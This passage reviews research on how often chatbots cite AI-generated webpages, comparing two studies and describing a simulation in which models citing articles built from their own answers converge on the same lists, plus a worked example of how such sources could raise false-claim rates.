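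Druck and Smith (2026), of Graphite, report much higher figures for ChatGPT in *RAG Collapse*. They found that 38.9 percent of the pages it cited in January 2026 were AI-generated, rising to 42.7 percent in June. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference from the 7.3 percent in Allaham and Diakopoulos's study, which asked about politics, health and the environment. Most of Druck and Smith's questions asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, and marketers have a strong incentive to publish pages that answer these. For their other questions, the June share was 27.5 percent. Druck and Smith also used a different detector, GPTZero, and counted pages it labelled as mixed.

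Druck and Smith then simulated what happens when a model finds articles based on its own answers. They gave a model a question and a set of real webpages, and had it answer ten times. They turned one of the answers into an article, replaced one of the webpages with it, and asked again. After 20 rounds with a version of GPT-5.2, all ten answers named exactly the same items for 88 percent of the comparison questions, up from 3 percent. In a more realistic version, where the new articles competed with the original pages in a search, the figure still reached 77 percent.

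The answers also changed. In a run that replaced every source in each round, the video game Half-Life appeared in all ten lists of the best games at the start and in none by the tenth round. The models cited their own articles more often than expected from the articles' share of the sources, even when some competing pages were also AI-generated.

This process would probably be slower and weaker on the real web, because people keep publishing new pages, which the simulation leaves out, and different models write the AI articles. The simulation measures variety, not accuracy, so the list the model ends up with could be right or wrong.

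Neither study measures whether chatbots pass on errors from AI-written pages. The share of sources that are AI-generated isn't enough to estimate this, because nobody has reliably measured how often such pages are wrong. Suppose that 5 percent of claims on human-written pages and 10 percent on AI-generated pages are false. If 16 percent of sources are AI-generated and each source supplies the same number of claims, the overall rate of false claims rises from 5 to 5.8 percent. The effect on a particular answer could be larger, since a chatbot might cite three pages that repeat the same model's mistake, making it look well supported. Researchers could measure how often chatbots pass on errors by checking the claims on cited AI-written pages and counting how many of the false ones reappear in the answers.
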